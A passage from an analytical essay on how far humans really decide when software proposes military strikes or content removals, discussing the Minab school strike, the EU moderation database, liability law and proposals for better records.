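X reported 20.87 million such actions, but the database has no entries from X in this category.

Snapchat attributed about 1.76 million database entries to formal notices of illegal content, but its report lists only 2,961 such actions, so it probably put other decisions in the wrong category. Misfiling explains only part of the gap between the database and the report, because Snapchat's entries total about 2.4 million while its report lists 19.8 million actions.

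A platform's reports and its database entries can also nearly match on the number of actions but differ on the share that was automated. YouTube's two counts for advertisements differ by less than 2 per cent. The researchers compared the automated shares using Cohen's *h*, which runs from 0 for equal proportions to about 3.14 for the largest possible difference, and got 1.5, roughly the gap between 95 per cent and 31 per cent. They had counted partially automated entries as automated, which should have brought the database closer to the reports.

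Pinterest may show how this happens. It labelled 99 per cent of its database entries as detected by people and decided by a partially automated process, but its report gives very high levels of sole automation. The median post was 372 days old when the decision about it was made. One possible explanation, which nobody outside Pinterest can confirm, is that a moderator judges one image and software then removes old copies of it. Pinterest would then be recording the moderator's part in the database entry for every copy, but counting the copies as the software's work in its report.

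Platforms may not be entirely to blame for the poor data. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) compared the database's categories for rule violations with the platforms' actual terms. It concludes that platforms may use catch-all categories partly because the database is poorly designed, not only because they are unwilling to be specific. *Automated Transparency* (2024), an early legal and statistical study, however, warned that platforms could use the database strategically to display compliance. Poor design might excuse Pinterest's labels, but it is a weaker excuse for X, which left out of its entries the automation it described in its own reports.

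Even with better definitions, outsiders still couldn't check an individual entry. Papaevangelou and Votta point out that entries contain no link to the post, and that none of the eight platforms reported what language the posts were in. A researcher who finds an entry marked "not automated" therefore can't look at the post to judge whether a person would plausibly have removed it. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) tested the format against ten questions that a record of a decision should answer. One was whether somebody could derive the decision again from the record, which the format doesn't allow.

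### Missing records

Some records may not exist. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that the Pentagon could not determine whether it had used AI in strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024. The investigation by Airwars and The Independent, described earlier, supports a narrower claim about one strike, which killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

The military spokesperson's "no way of knowing" means only that the spokesperson could not match this strike to the technology chief's remark about Maven. The reason might be poor coordination rather than a missing record. But the military said it had already completed a comprehensive internal investigation, which found no indication of AI. If the investigators had a record of how the target was found, the spokesperson could have used it to answer the question.

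Investigators may never have looked into the role of technology in choosing targets. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined it. In 2025 the agency that runs Maven's image analysis disclosed that it puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products. If that notice stays attached when an analyst copies the product into a target file, it could show a future investigator that AI contributed, but not whether the analyst checked the product first.

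In 2022 the Pentagon planned to keep better records of civilian harm. Its action plan contained 133 actions due by the end of September 2025, including a shared data platform for incident reports. In May 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had hired specialist staff, opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and set up a steering committee. That month the Army secretary and the acting policy chief proposed to abolish the centre or cut it sharply.

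Hegseth had announced no decision on these proposals by April 2026, but much of the work had stopped anyway. The committee held no meetings after December 2024. The centre lost many of its staff and leaders, and other commands lost or reassigned their specialists. An official at one command said the command had largely given up its staff and duties in this area by March 2025. The Army stopped paying for the data platform, which was due to go into use on 1 October 2025.

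The day after the review's date, the commander of the war in Iran said that the United States had no way to corroborate reported strikes on schools and hospitals. The Intercept (2026) points out that the abandoned platform could have helped. But it might not have been ready, because the inspector general also found that people who tested it could not use it. The platform was also meant to store reports of harm, and the review mentions no plan to record how staff had approved a strike or whether software had proposed it.

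Two other findings concern judgement more directly. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers, had not set the level of confidence that intelligence must reach before a commander can treat a target as positively identified. It had also not given harm assessors a standard list of questions, which could have included whether software nominated the target and what the approver saw. The Joint Staff objected to the first finding, saying the plan had required it only to standardise terminology. Elbridge Colby, the policy chief, said the department was complying with the law and did not need a plan to ensure compliance.

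Platforms can lose track of their evidence too. Some told Appeals Centre Europe that they could not find the post that had led them to suspend an account.

### Secrecy and incentives

Armed forces also keep secret much of what they do record. The full report on the Kabul strike is classified, and the April 2026 targeting doctrine is unclassified but unpublished. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) found it unclear how and how much American forces were using Maven in Iran. An expert quoted in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) thought an AI error at Minab was possible, but could not judge without knowing what intelligence went into the system or how it generated targets.

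Platforms can cite commercial confidentiality to withhold information. They publish many statistics, but *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) finds that many platforms don't clearly explain how they compiled them. The accuracy figures in the harmonised reports have the same weakness.

The people who know how much a person decided often benefit from describing it selectively. Armed forces have good reasons to emphasise human control, because the law of war places its duties on people and the public dislikes the idea of machines that kill. But commanders also want to look fast. In March Admiral Cooper praised AI tools for helping leaders to "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Senior officials have credited Maven with identifying top-priority targets in Iran, according to the Arms Control Association. Suppliers want to sell their systems.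 The Brennan Center, an American policy institute, puts Palantir's defence revenue for 2025 at $903 million and Anduril's at $912 million, a record for each.

A mistake can reverse these incentives. After a wrong strike, the supplier would want people to blame the officers, and the officers might want them to blame the software. Albergotti's sources held people responsible for Minab, but they were unnamed, so readers can't tell which of them had an interest in saying so.

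Platforms are in a similar position. A high automated share suggests low costs and quick removals, which pleases investors and politicians who want harmful posts gone. But when a user appeals, EU law gives the company a reason to emphasise the role of its staff. If software proposes each decision and a person confirms it, the company can truthfully describe the same process as automated or as human.

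For this reason, statements that embarrass the speaker deserve more weight. Central Command, for example, gained nothing by admitting that it could not place the strike that killed al-Rawi.

### Work divided among many people

Even a complete, public record of the approval might not show where the decision was made. At Minab, an intelligence agency classified the building as military, Maven recommended the site, several groups of reviewers passed it, and a commander approved the strike. A log of the approval would give the commander's name and the time, but it would not show that an unchanged database entry had largely determined the outcome years earlier.

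The removal of a satirical post can involve just as many people. Policy staff write a rule with no exception for satire, contractors label the examples that train the classifier, and an engineer sets its threshold. A moderator then follows the decision tree and clicks "remove". The database would record this whole process under one of three labels.

One way to work out who made a decision is to measure how often each person changes the outcome. If moderators reject only 2 of every 100 removals that software proposes, the people who built the software and set its threshold determine nearly all the results. But the moderators may have thought carefully about each post and agreed with the software, so this measures influence more than judgement.

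Combining the work in one program could make it easier to trace. An investigator would have had to collect records from each of the separate systems that Maven replaced. A single platform could log every step in one place, from the first detection to the approval, but there is no public information on whether Maven does this.

An essay in Lawfare argues that the use of AI matters less than the flaws in how the Pentagon selects targets. This is persuasive for Minab, where the entry for the building was wrong before Maven existed. But repairing a flawed process requires finding the step that failed, which requires the same records.

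### Records that would measure judgement

Five kinds of record would answer most of the question.

| Record | Strikes today | Posts today |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each item | No published figures; some accounts from unnamed officers | Platforms publish time to a decision, which includes waiting in the queue |
| What the screen displayed | Some video and transcripts, mainly after inquiries or lawsuits | Not in the EU database |
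| How often reviewers disagree with the machine | No published figures | Platforms publish reversals on appeal, but not how often first reviewers reject a flag |
| Results of planted errors | The U.S. Army has used false alarms in Patriot training; no published catch rates | No published figures |
| Version of the model and its threshold | A notice on some AI products, with no public sign that it gives the version | Not in the EU database |

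Armed forces and platforms may privately collect more than this, as Meta does in its audits. The Senate's draft bill would require further records for autonomous systems.

None of these records is enough alone. A long review time may mean that the analyst was thinking or that they had gone for coffee. A low rate of disagreement may mean that the machine is excellent or that nobody is checking it. Planted errors help to separate these last two explanations. Using the symbols from the earlier section on checking machines, the share of outputs that reviewers override is

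*o* = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*w*

where *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and *w* the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly reject. An organisation can observe *o* in ordinary work. It can estimate *c* by planting known errors and *w* by planting cases that it knows to be correct. Rearranging gives

*e* = (*o* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

If reviewers override 5.8 per cent of outputs, catch 40 per cent of planted errors and reject 2 per cent of planted correct cases, the machine is wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The organisation then knows how accurate its machine is and how much its reviewers improve the results.

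The accuracy of the estimate depends partly on how many errors are planted. With 100, the catch rate would be uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the machine's error rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 14 per cent. The planted errors must also be as hard to spot as real ones. If they are too obvious, reviewers will seem more careful than they are.

Operational security is a serious objection to publishing such figures. An enemy who learned that analysts had 30 seconds per target might swamp them with decoys, and one who knew the model's version could look for camouflage that defeats it. But an army could keep detailed logs secret, show them to inspectors with security clearance, and publish totals a year or two later. Airwars has already used declassified Pentagon documents to find cases where staff re-examined better images only after somebody alleged civilian harm,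 and discovered that the weapons they thought they had seen were never there. These errors could be found only because there was a record of what the first viewers saw.

Internal inspection depends on the inspector's access and independence. The DoD Office of Inspector General can examine targeting, and in May 2026 it announced an evaluation of U.S. Southern Command's targeting process. But during its civilian-harm review, officials refused to let it observe a steering committee meeting or use the tool that tracked the action plan's progress. Just Security notes concerns about the office's political independence, because the Trump administration dismissed the previous inspector general and the successor had ties to the administration. The review was still critical of the department, and many of its findings matched earlier research by CIVIC.

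For platforms, the main objection is privacy, because a log of what a moderator saw would contain users' posts and sometimes their private messages. *Record Sufficiency* accepts that such a log can't go into a public database and doesn't treat its absence there as a defect. Platforms could keep the logs and open them to regulators or approved researchers. EU law already gives such researchers a right to some data, though Trujillo and colleagues point to substantial obstacles in practice. They also cite a proposal to check the public figures against platforms' internal data.

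Moderators have a claim to privacy as well. Timing every decision would give employers another way to press them to work faster. In a small language, a published statistic could also expose one person. When Meta had only one Maltese reviewer, for example, an override rate for Maltese would have been that reviewer's personal record. The company could avoid this by publishing figures only for languages with, say, ten or more reviewers, but the public would then learn nothing about the languages with the fewest reviewers.

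## Who answers when an approved decision is wrong

Even a complete log of an approval is of little use unless somebody can act on it. The approver, the commanders above them, the state and the software supplier could each be held accountable for a wrong strike. When a moderation decision is wrong, the platform is nearly always the one held accountable, because the law rarely holds the moderator or the executive who wrote the rule responsible.

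### The person who approved the strike

Liability for war crimes depends mostly on what the accused intended and knew. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. A mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent. An officer who approves a strike on a school, honestly believing it is a naval base, intends to hit a naval base, so the defence can succeed even if the belief was careless.

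German prosecutors reached a similar result after the 2009 bombing of fuel tankers near Kunduz. They closed their investigation of the German commander in 2010 because he had believed that only insurgents were at the scene. The lack of a prosecution doesn't make such a strike lawful, because some violations of the law of war are not war crimes, as Rona explains in *The Iranian School Strike* (2026).

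Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a conviction. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and goes ahead anyway, whereas a negligent person fails to notice a risk they should have noticed. The UN mission on Iran applied the recklessness standard to the Minab school strike. According to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, the mission found that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object, and that its failure to update its databases and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence".

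Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, disputes that international tribunals' decisions have made recklessness a general standard for war crimes. In *The Attack on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz* (Opinio Juris, 2020), he applied the argument to the 2015 American air attack that killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz. He concluded that the attack was not a war crime and, in any case, had not been reckless.

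A conviction over Minab would be difficult even under the UN mission's standard. The mission attributed awareness of the risk to the United States, but a prosecutor would have to prove that a particular person was aware of it. If CNN's sources are right that senior officers saw warnings about old intelligence, those officers may have known enough. But an approver who assumed, even carelessly, that Maven had already screened out stale files may not have been aware of the risk, which would help the defence.

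Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* makes a similar distinction. If the attackers failed to recognise the school, Amnesty would call the failure gross negligence and a serious violation of the law of war. If they knew that a school stood beside the compound and attacked without feasible precautions, such as waiting until night, Amnesty would consider the attack reckless and want a war crimes investigation.

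The American military can punish mere carelessness as dereliction of duty under Article 92 of its criminal code. According to *Minab Revisited* (2026), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, this is a more realistic route than the Rome Statute, because a prosecutor would only have to prove that somebody had a duty and culpably neglected it.

Proving the duty could still be hard. American doctrine makes target vetting optional, and the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that a review by civilian-harm staff had become routine but was never mandatory. An officer who skips an optional check may have shown poor judgement without disobeying an order. The agency responsible for the school's database entry had a duty to keep it current, but its analysts did not approve the strike.

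### The commander

A commander who orders an unlawful strike is responsible for that order. Under the separate doctrine of command responsibility, commanders also answer for crimes by their subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish. Under the Rome Statute, this includes military commanders who did not know about the crimes but should have.

Command responsibility requires a subordinate who has committed a crime. A commander who let staff approve whatever the software proposed might meet the doctrine's "should have known" standard, which is close to negligence. But if every analyst and officer made an honest mistake, the commander isn't liable under the doctrine. The software can't count as the subordinate, because a program can't commit a crime.

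Decisions about staffing and policy are even further removed from any one strike. The Los Angeles Times reported that Hegseth's cuts left fewer than 20 people in the affected civilian-harm teams. Lawfare has argued that investigators should consider whether his changes helped to enable the attack. They may well have, but weakening the checks on every target does not amount to ordering an attack on a school.

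Congress is probably the best forum for judging that kind of decision, because its members can question officials, withhold money and impeach. But they need to know what happened, and in July they were still asking the Pentagon for its findings on the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

### The state and its victims

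States are responsible for what their armed forces do, even without proof that a particular officer had criminal intent. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare makes a state that breaks the rules liable to pay compensation, and this principle is now customary law. *Mistakes in War* (2024), an article that examines the U.S. military's own assessments of civilian casualties, therefore considers states as well as individuals. For Minab, the legal question would be whether the United States did everything feasible to verify the target, and the UN mission found that it did not.

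The victims' main problem is finding a court. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The UN mission is not a court, and Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* quotes the State Department's refusal to "give credibility" to its findings. American courts generally reject claims that arise from combat. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the dead sued the government and the makers of the ship's Aegis system, and the courts rejected their claims.

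Iran had more success by taking the United States to the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the United States settled the case and agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims, or about $250,000 for each victim, without admitting liability. The settlement took almost eight years. One of the treaties Iran relied on is no longer available, because the United States announced in 2018 that it was withdrawing from it.

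Relatives of those killed near Kunduz in 2009 could take their cases to European courts, but they lost too. Germany's highest civil court rejected their claims for damages in 2016, and in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found the German criminal investigation adequate. Germany had voluntarily paid each affected family $5,000.

The United States also makes voluntary payments, as it did after Uruzgan. In 2019 Congress authorised up to $3 million a year for them. A full year's allowance would come to about $19,000 for each of the 157 people the UN mission counted dead at Minab. The law also requires a commander to determine that the recipient is friendly to the United States, which may rule out many families in a country that American forces are bombing.

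Victims are also owed an investigation. The UN Human Rights Office said the force that carried out the attack must investigate it, publish the findings and ensure redress, according to JURIST's *UN demands investigation into US-Israeli strike on Iranian girls’ school* (2026). This arrangement is weak because the force investigates itself. Admiral Cooper, whose command carried out the strike, ordered the inquiry, although an officer from outside the command submitted the first version of the report. The families can't use the report to support a claim while it is secret.

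### The supplier

In the suit over the Iranian airliner, the court held that combat claims against Aegis's manufacturers also failed. Even outside combat, American law shields a contractor from liability if it followed specifications the government approved and warned the government about dangers that only the contractor knew of.

Palantir denies responsibility for the data behind the Minab strike, and its contracts seem to support this. If a court did hear a claim, it might ask whether Palantir knew that staff were relying on Maven to catch stale intelligence. The Los Angeles Times reports that it is unclear why staff expected this of Maven, and that Palantir has employees with security clearances inside Central Command's headquarters. Those employees could have heard about the misunderstanding, but no public evidence shows that they did.

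The government could also write the duty into its next contract. Palantir built checking tools after the strike, and a person familiar with them said they had already caught some anomalies. If the contract required such a check and stated how often it must work, the Pentagon could enforce that standard.

### The platform

A moderator who wrongly removes a post may get a bad audit score but is very unlikely to end up in court. Executives face only slightly more legal risk. Britain's Online Safety Act can make senior managers criminally liable in some circumstances, such as when a company fails to give the regulator information, but not for an ordinary mistake about a post.

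In the US, Section 230 protects platforms when they remove posts in good faith and also when they leave posts up, because courts can't treat a platform as the publisher of what its users write. In the EU, a platform isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it has to act quickly once it finds out. When a reviewer there is unsure about a reported post, removing it is therefore usually safer for the company than leaving it up.

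The EU can fine a large platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Digital Services Act. The fines are meant for failures of a platform's system, such as an appeals process that doesn't work. The first was €120 million against X in December 2025, for misleading blue ticks, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. A fine can push a company to handle millions of appeals better, but none of the money goes to the users who lost their appeals.

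Users can claim compensation under the Act if they prove that a breach caused them loss, but a platform that followed the correct procedure and still reached the wrong decision may not have breached the Act. Contract law sometimes works better. In 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ordered Facebook to restore deleted posts because its terms didn't guarantee users notice and a chance to respond. A shop owner can put a figure on the loss from a wrongful suspension by showing lost sales, which is harder for someone who has lost contact with friends and ten years of photographs.

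### The Kenyan cases against Meta

Kenyan courts are considering whether Meta has to answer for moderation work it outsourced. Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts for the contractor Sama in Nairobi, sued Meta and Sama in 2022. He alleged that the work had traumatised him and that Sama had dismissed him for trying to organise his colleagues. The next year, about 185 moderators sued Meta, Sama and another contractor, Majorel, over the loss of their jobs and an alleged refusal to rehire them.

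Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it, because it wasn't based in the country and the contractors employed the moderators. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that both cases could go ahead. If Meta had won, the moderators could have pursued only the contractors in Kenya, even though Meta wrote the rules they applied and supplied the posts they reviewed.

Another case concerns posts that stayed up. Abrham Meareg's father, an Ethiopian chemistry professor, was shot dead in November 2021 after Facebook users posted attacks on him and revealed where he could be found. Meareg and his fellow petitioners say that Meta's algorithms promoted hateful posts during the war in Ethiopia and that the company had too few moderators for the region. They want a compensation fund and changes to how Facebook works. In April 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that it could hear the case.

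These rulings settle where the claims can be heard, but not whether Meta is liable. It is unclear how close any of the cases had come to a final judgment by late 2026. The petitioners in the Ethiopian case will have to connect a decision about staffing or ranking to one man's death, a problem similar to connecting Hegseth's cuts to Minab.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be blamed when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. He considered three candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes make mistakes, and they can't predict what it will choose after it has learned from experience. The commander sent it out but did not control its choice. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons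 is wrong, because a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, reply that a weapon reaches the battlefield only through a chain of human decisions, so there is always a chain of responsibility. Sparrow had considered a version of this argument. He accepted that commanders can take responsibility for the risk of a weapon going astray, as they do with artillery, but thought it unfair to hold them responsible once the machine really chose its own targets.

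The critics are right about most weapons in use. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia reportedly had no operator, but people had programmed it to attack a petrol station and sent it over a city, so it is fair to blame them. Blame is harder to assign when a well-tested weapon, used with care, makes a rare mistake. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare this to engineering, where a bridge built to a proper safety standard may still collapse without anyone being to blame. Someone is still responsible for setting the standard, but armies don't publish the error rate they consider tolerable, so outsiders can't judge whether it was set responsibly.

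Sparrow's conclusion would lead to a ban. Davidovic considers banning language-model agents from data fusion and battle management, but rejects this as unrealistic.

The Minab strike suggests that a responsibility gap can also arise without an autonomous weapon. The analyst who noticed the school in 2019 had no authority over the strike, and whoever approved it apparently didn't know about the school. Each person's share of the failure may be too small or too innocent for a conviction, even though the institution as a whole had everything it needed to avoid the mistake.

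### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can end up absorbing the blame for a failure, even if the operator had little control over what happened. This protects the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

For example, in 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking away from the road. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation, but prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber. She had been careless, but the company had given her a long, uneventful monitoring task, which people do badly.

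Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) warns that the law could hold the last person to approve a target responsible for an outcome that they had neither the time nor the information to prevent. An analyst who spends 20 seconds on each name from Lavender would clearly be at risk of this.

But the military cases mostly don't fit. Nobody was punished for the Kabul strike. The penalties for the Uruzgan strike were only administrative, and the inquiries into that strike and the Tornado shootdown both covered much more than the actions of the people at the controls. No punishment over Minab appears to have been made public.

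Military approvers often escape blame, probably in part because armed forces usually investigate their own members, whereas Uber's driver faced a civilian prosecutor. A commander who wants officers to approve strikes quickly has a reason not to punish honest mistakes. War crimes law also protects approvers through the defence of mistake. In these cases, the institution avoids blame too, by pointing out that a human made the decision and that humans make mistakes.

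Content moderation is closer to Elish's description, because a moderator who departs from a bad rule can get a lower audit score, while the person who wrote the rule may never hear of the problem. But the blame stays inside the company, and the user does not know whom to blame.

### Four ways to assign responsibility

One response is to keep human approval but make it demanding. An article in Small Wars Journal proposes that operators must be able to explain why the system recommends a target and what the system's shortcomings are, have a realistic amount of time to decide, and be free to reject a recommendation even when the software assigns it high confidence.

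At Minab, an approver could have passed the first half of the comprehension test by explaining that the database listed the building as part of a naval base. But anyone who had to explain Maven's shortcomings should have learned that it didn't check for stale intelligence. The time needed would also have been manageable. Ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets is about 167 hours of work, which seven people could do in three eight-hour days. Ten minutes may be enough to open a recent satellite picture, if the reviewer has access to one.

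The same rule would help people whose accounts are wrongly suspended. Facebook received 3.8 million complaints about closed accounts in the EU in half a year. Spending ten minutes on each would occupy about 630 full-time reviewers, which is expensive but possible for a company of Meta's size. A reviewer who can't find the post or activity behind a suspension would also fail the comprehension test, and should restore the account.

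In an essay for the Lieber Institute, Carey proposes moving responsibility from individual approvals to earlier decisions. Testers would certify how reliably each weapon performs a given task. Commanders would then divide the battlefield into cells, rate the risk in each, and set the highest level of autonomy allowed there for a limited time. A drone might attack vehicles by itself in an empty cell but need a higher certification or direct human control in one with a hospital. The drone would carry the map on board and switch to its most restrictive mode when the time ran out, so jamming could not remove the limits.

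The map would record who rated each cell and when, so investigators could ask that person whether the rating was right. Carey also mentions a proposal by David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, to have commanders assign weights to the requirements of the law of war, which the machine would follow. Both ideas give investigators a real decision to examine, but they don't make a conviction much easier, because a commander who rated a cell carefully but wrongly has also made an honest mistake.

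Carey's map is designed for autonomous drones. It would probably not have saved the school, because an officer using the same old database would have marked the building as military. Its most useful feature is the expiry date. If database entries had expired unless someone checked them against a recent image and renewed them, the school's entry would have come up for review many times. But reviewers looked at the site repeatedly and missed the change, so renewal would have to require more than a signature.

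On a platform, the equivalent would be a named executive who approves each filter's threshold for a limited period. That executive would answer for a filter that wrongly closes 10,000 accounts, but the arrangement would do very little for one user whose account is an unusual exception to a generally good rule.

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They borrow from mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose and limits of an operation and subordinates decide how to carry it out. The machine would act as a subordinate within the commander's intent. They argue that close control wastes the advantages of autonomy and fails when an enemy cuts the communications link.

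Mission command works partly because human subordinates can explain and answer for how they used their freedom, which a machine can't do. Hepworth and colleagues themselves list mutual trust as a principle that doesn't apply to machines. A commander who delegated discretion to a machine would keep all of the accountability. At Minab, the intent was to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and a strike on a supposed naval building was consistent with that. Similarly, if a platform told its software to close accounts run by scammers, closing the account of an honest user who looked like a scammer would be consistent with that instruction.

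Kate Devitt's earlier version of the idea is more concrete. She proposed directives that set out in advance what a system may do in particular situations, modelled on the instructions patients leave for their doctors. A directive forbidding attacks on any building without a recent picture of it might well have saved the school.

Before the strike, an independent auditor who compared a random sample of target files with current pictures would probably have found that many were out of date, even if the sample missed Minab. Afterwards, investigators could use a log of who had opened the warnings about old intelligence to help distinguish a reckless officer from one who never knew of the risk. For the suspended user, a log of the evidence would give an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe something to review.

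But a log can also create a moral crumple zone. Recording that an analyst clicked "approve" after 20 seconds is much easier than recording why a commander demanded 1,000 targets in a day. If the log covers only the click, investigators will find the analyst first. It should also include the deadline, the staffing, the threshold and the names of the people who set them.
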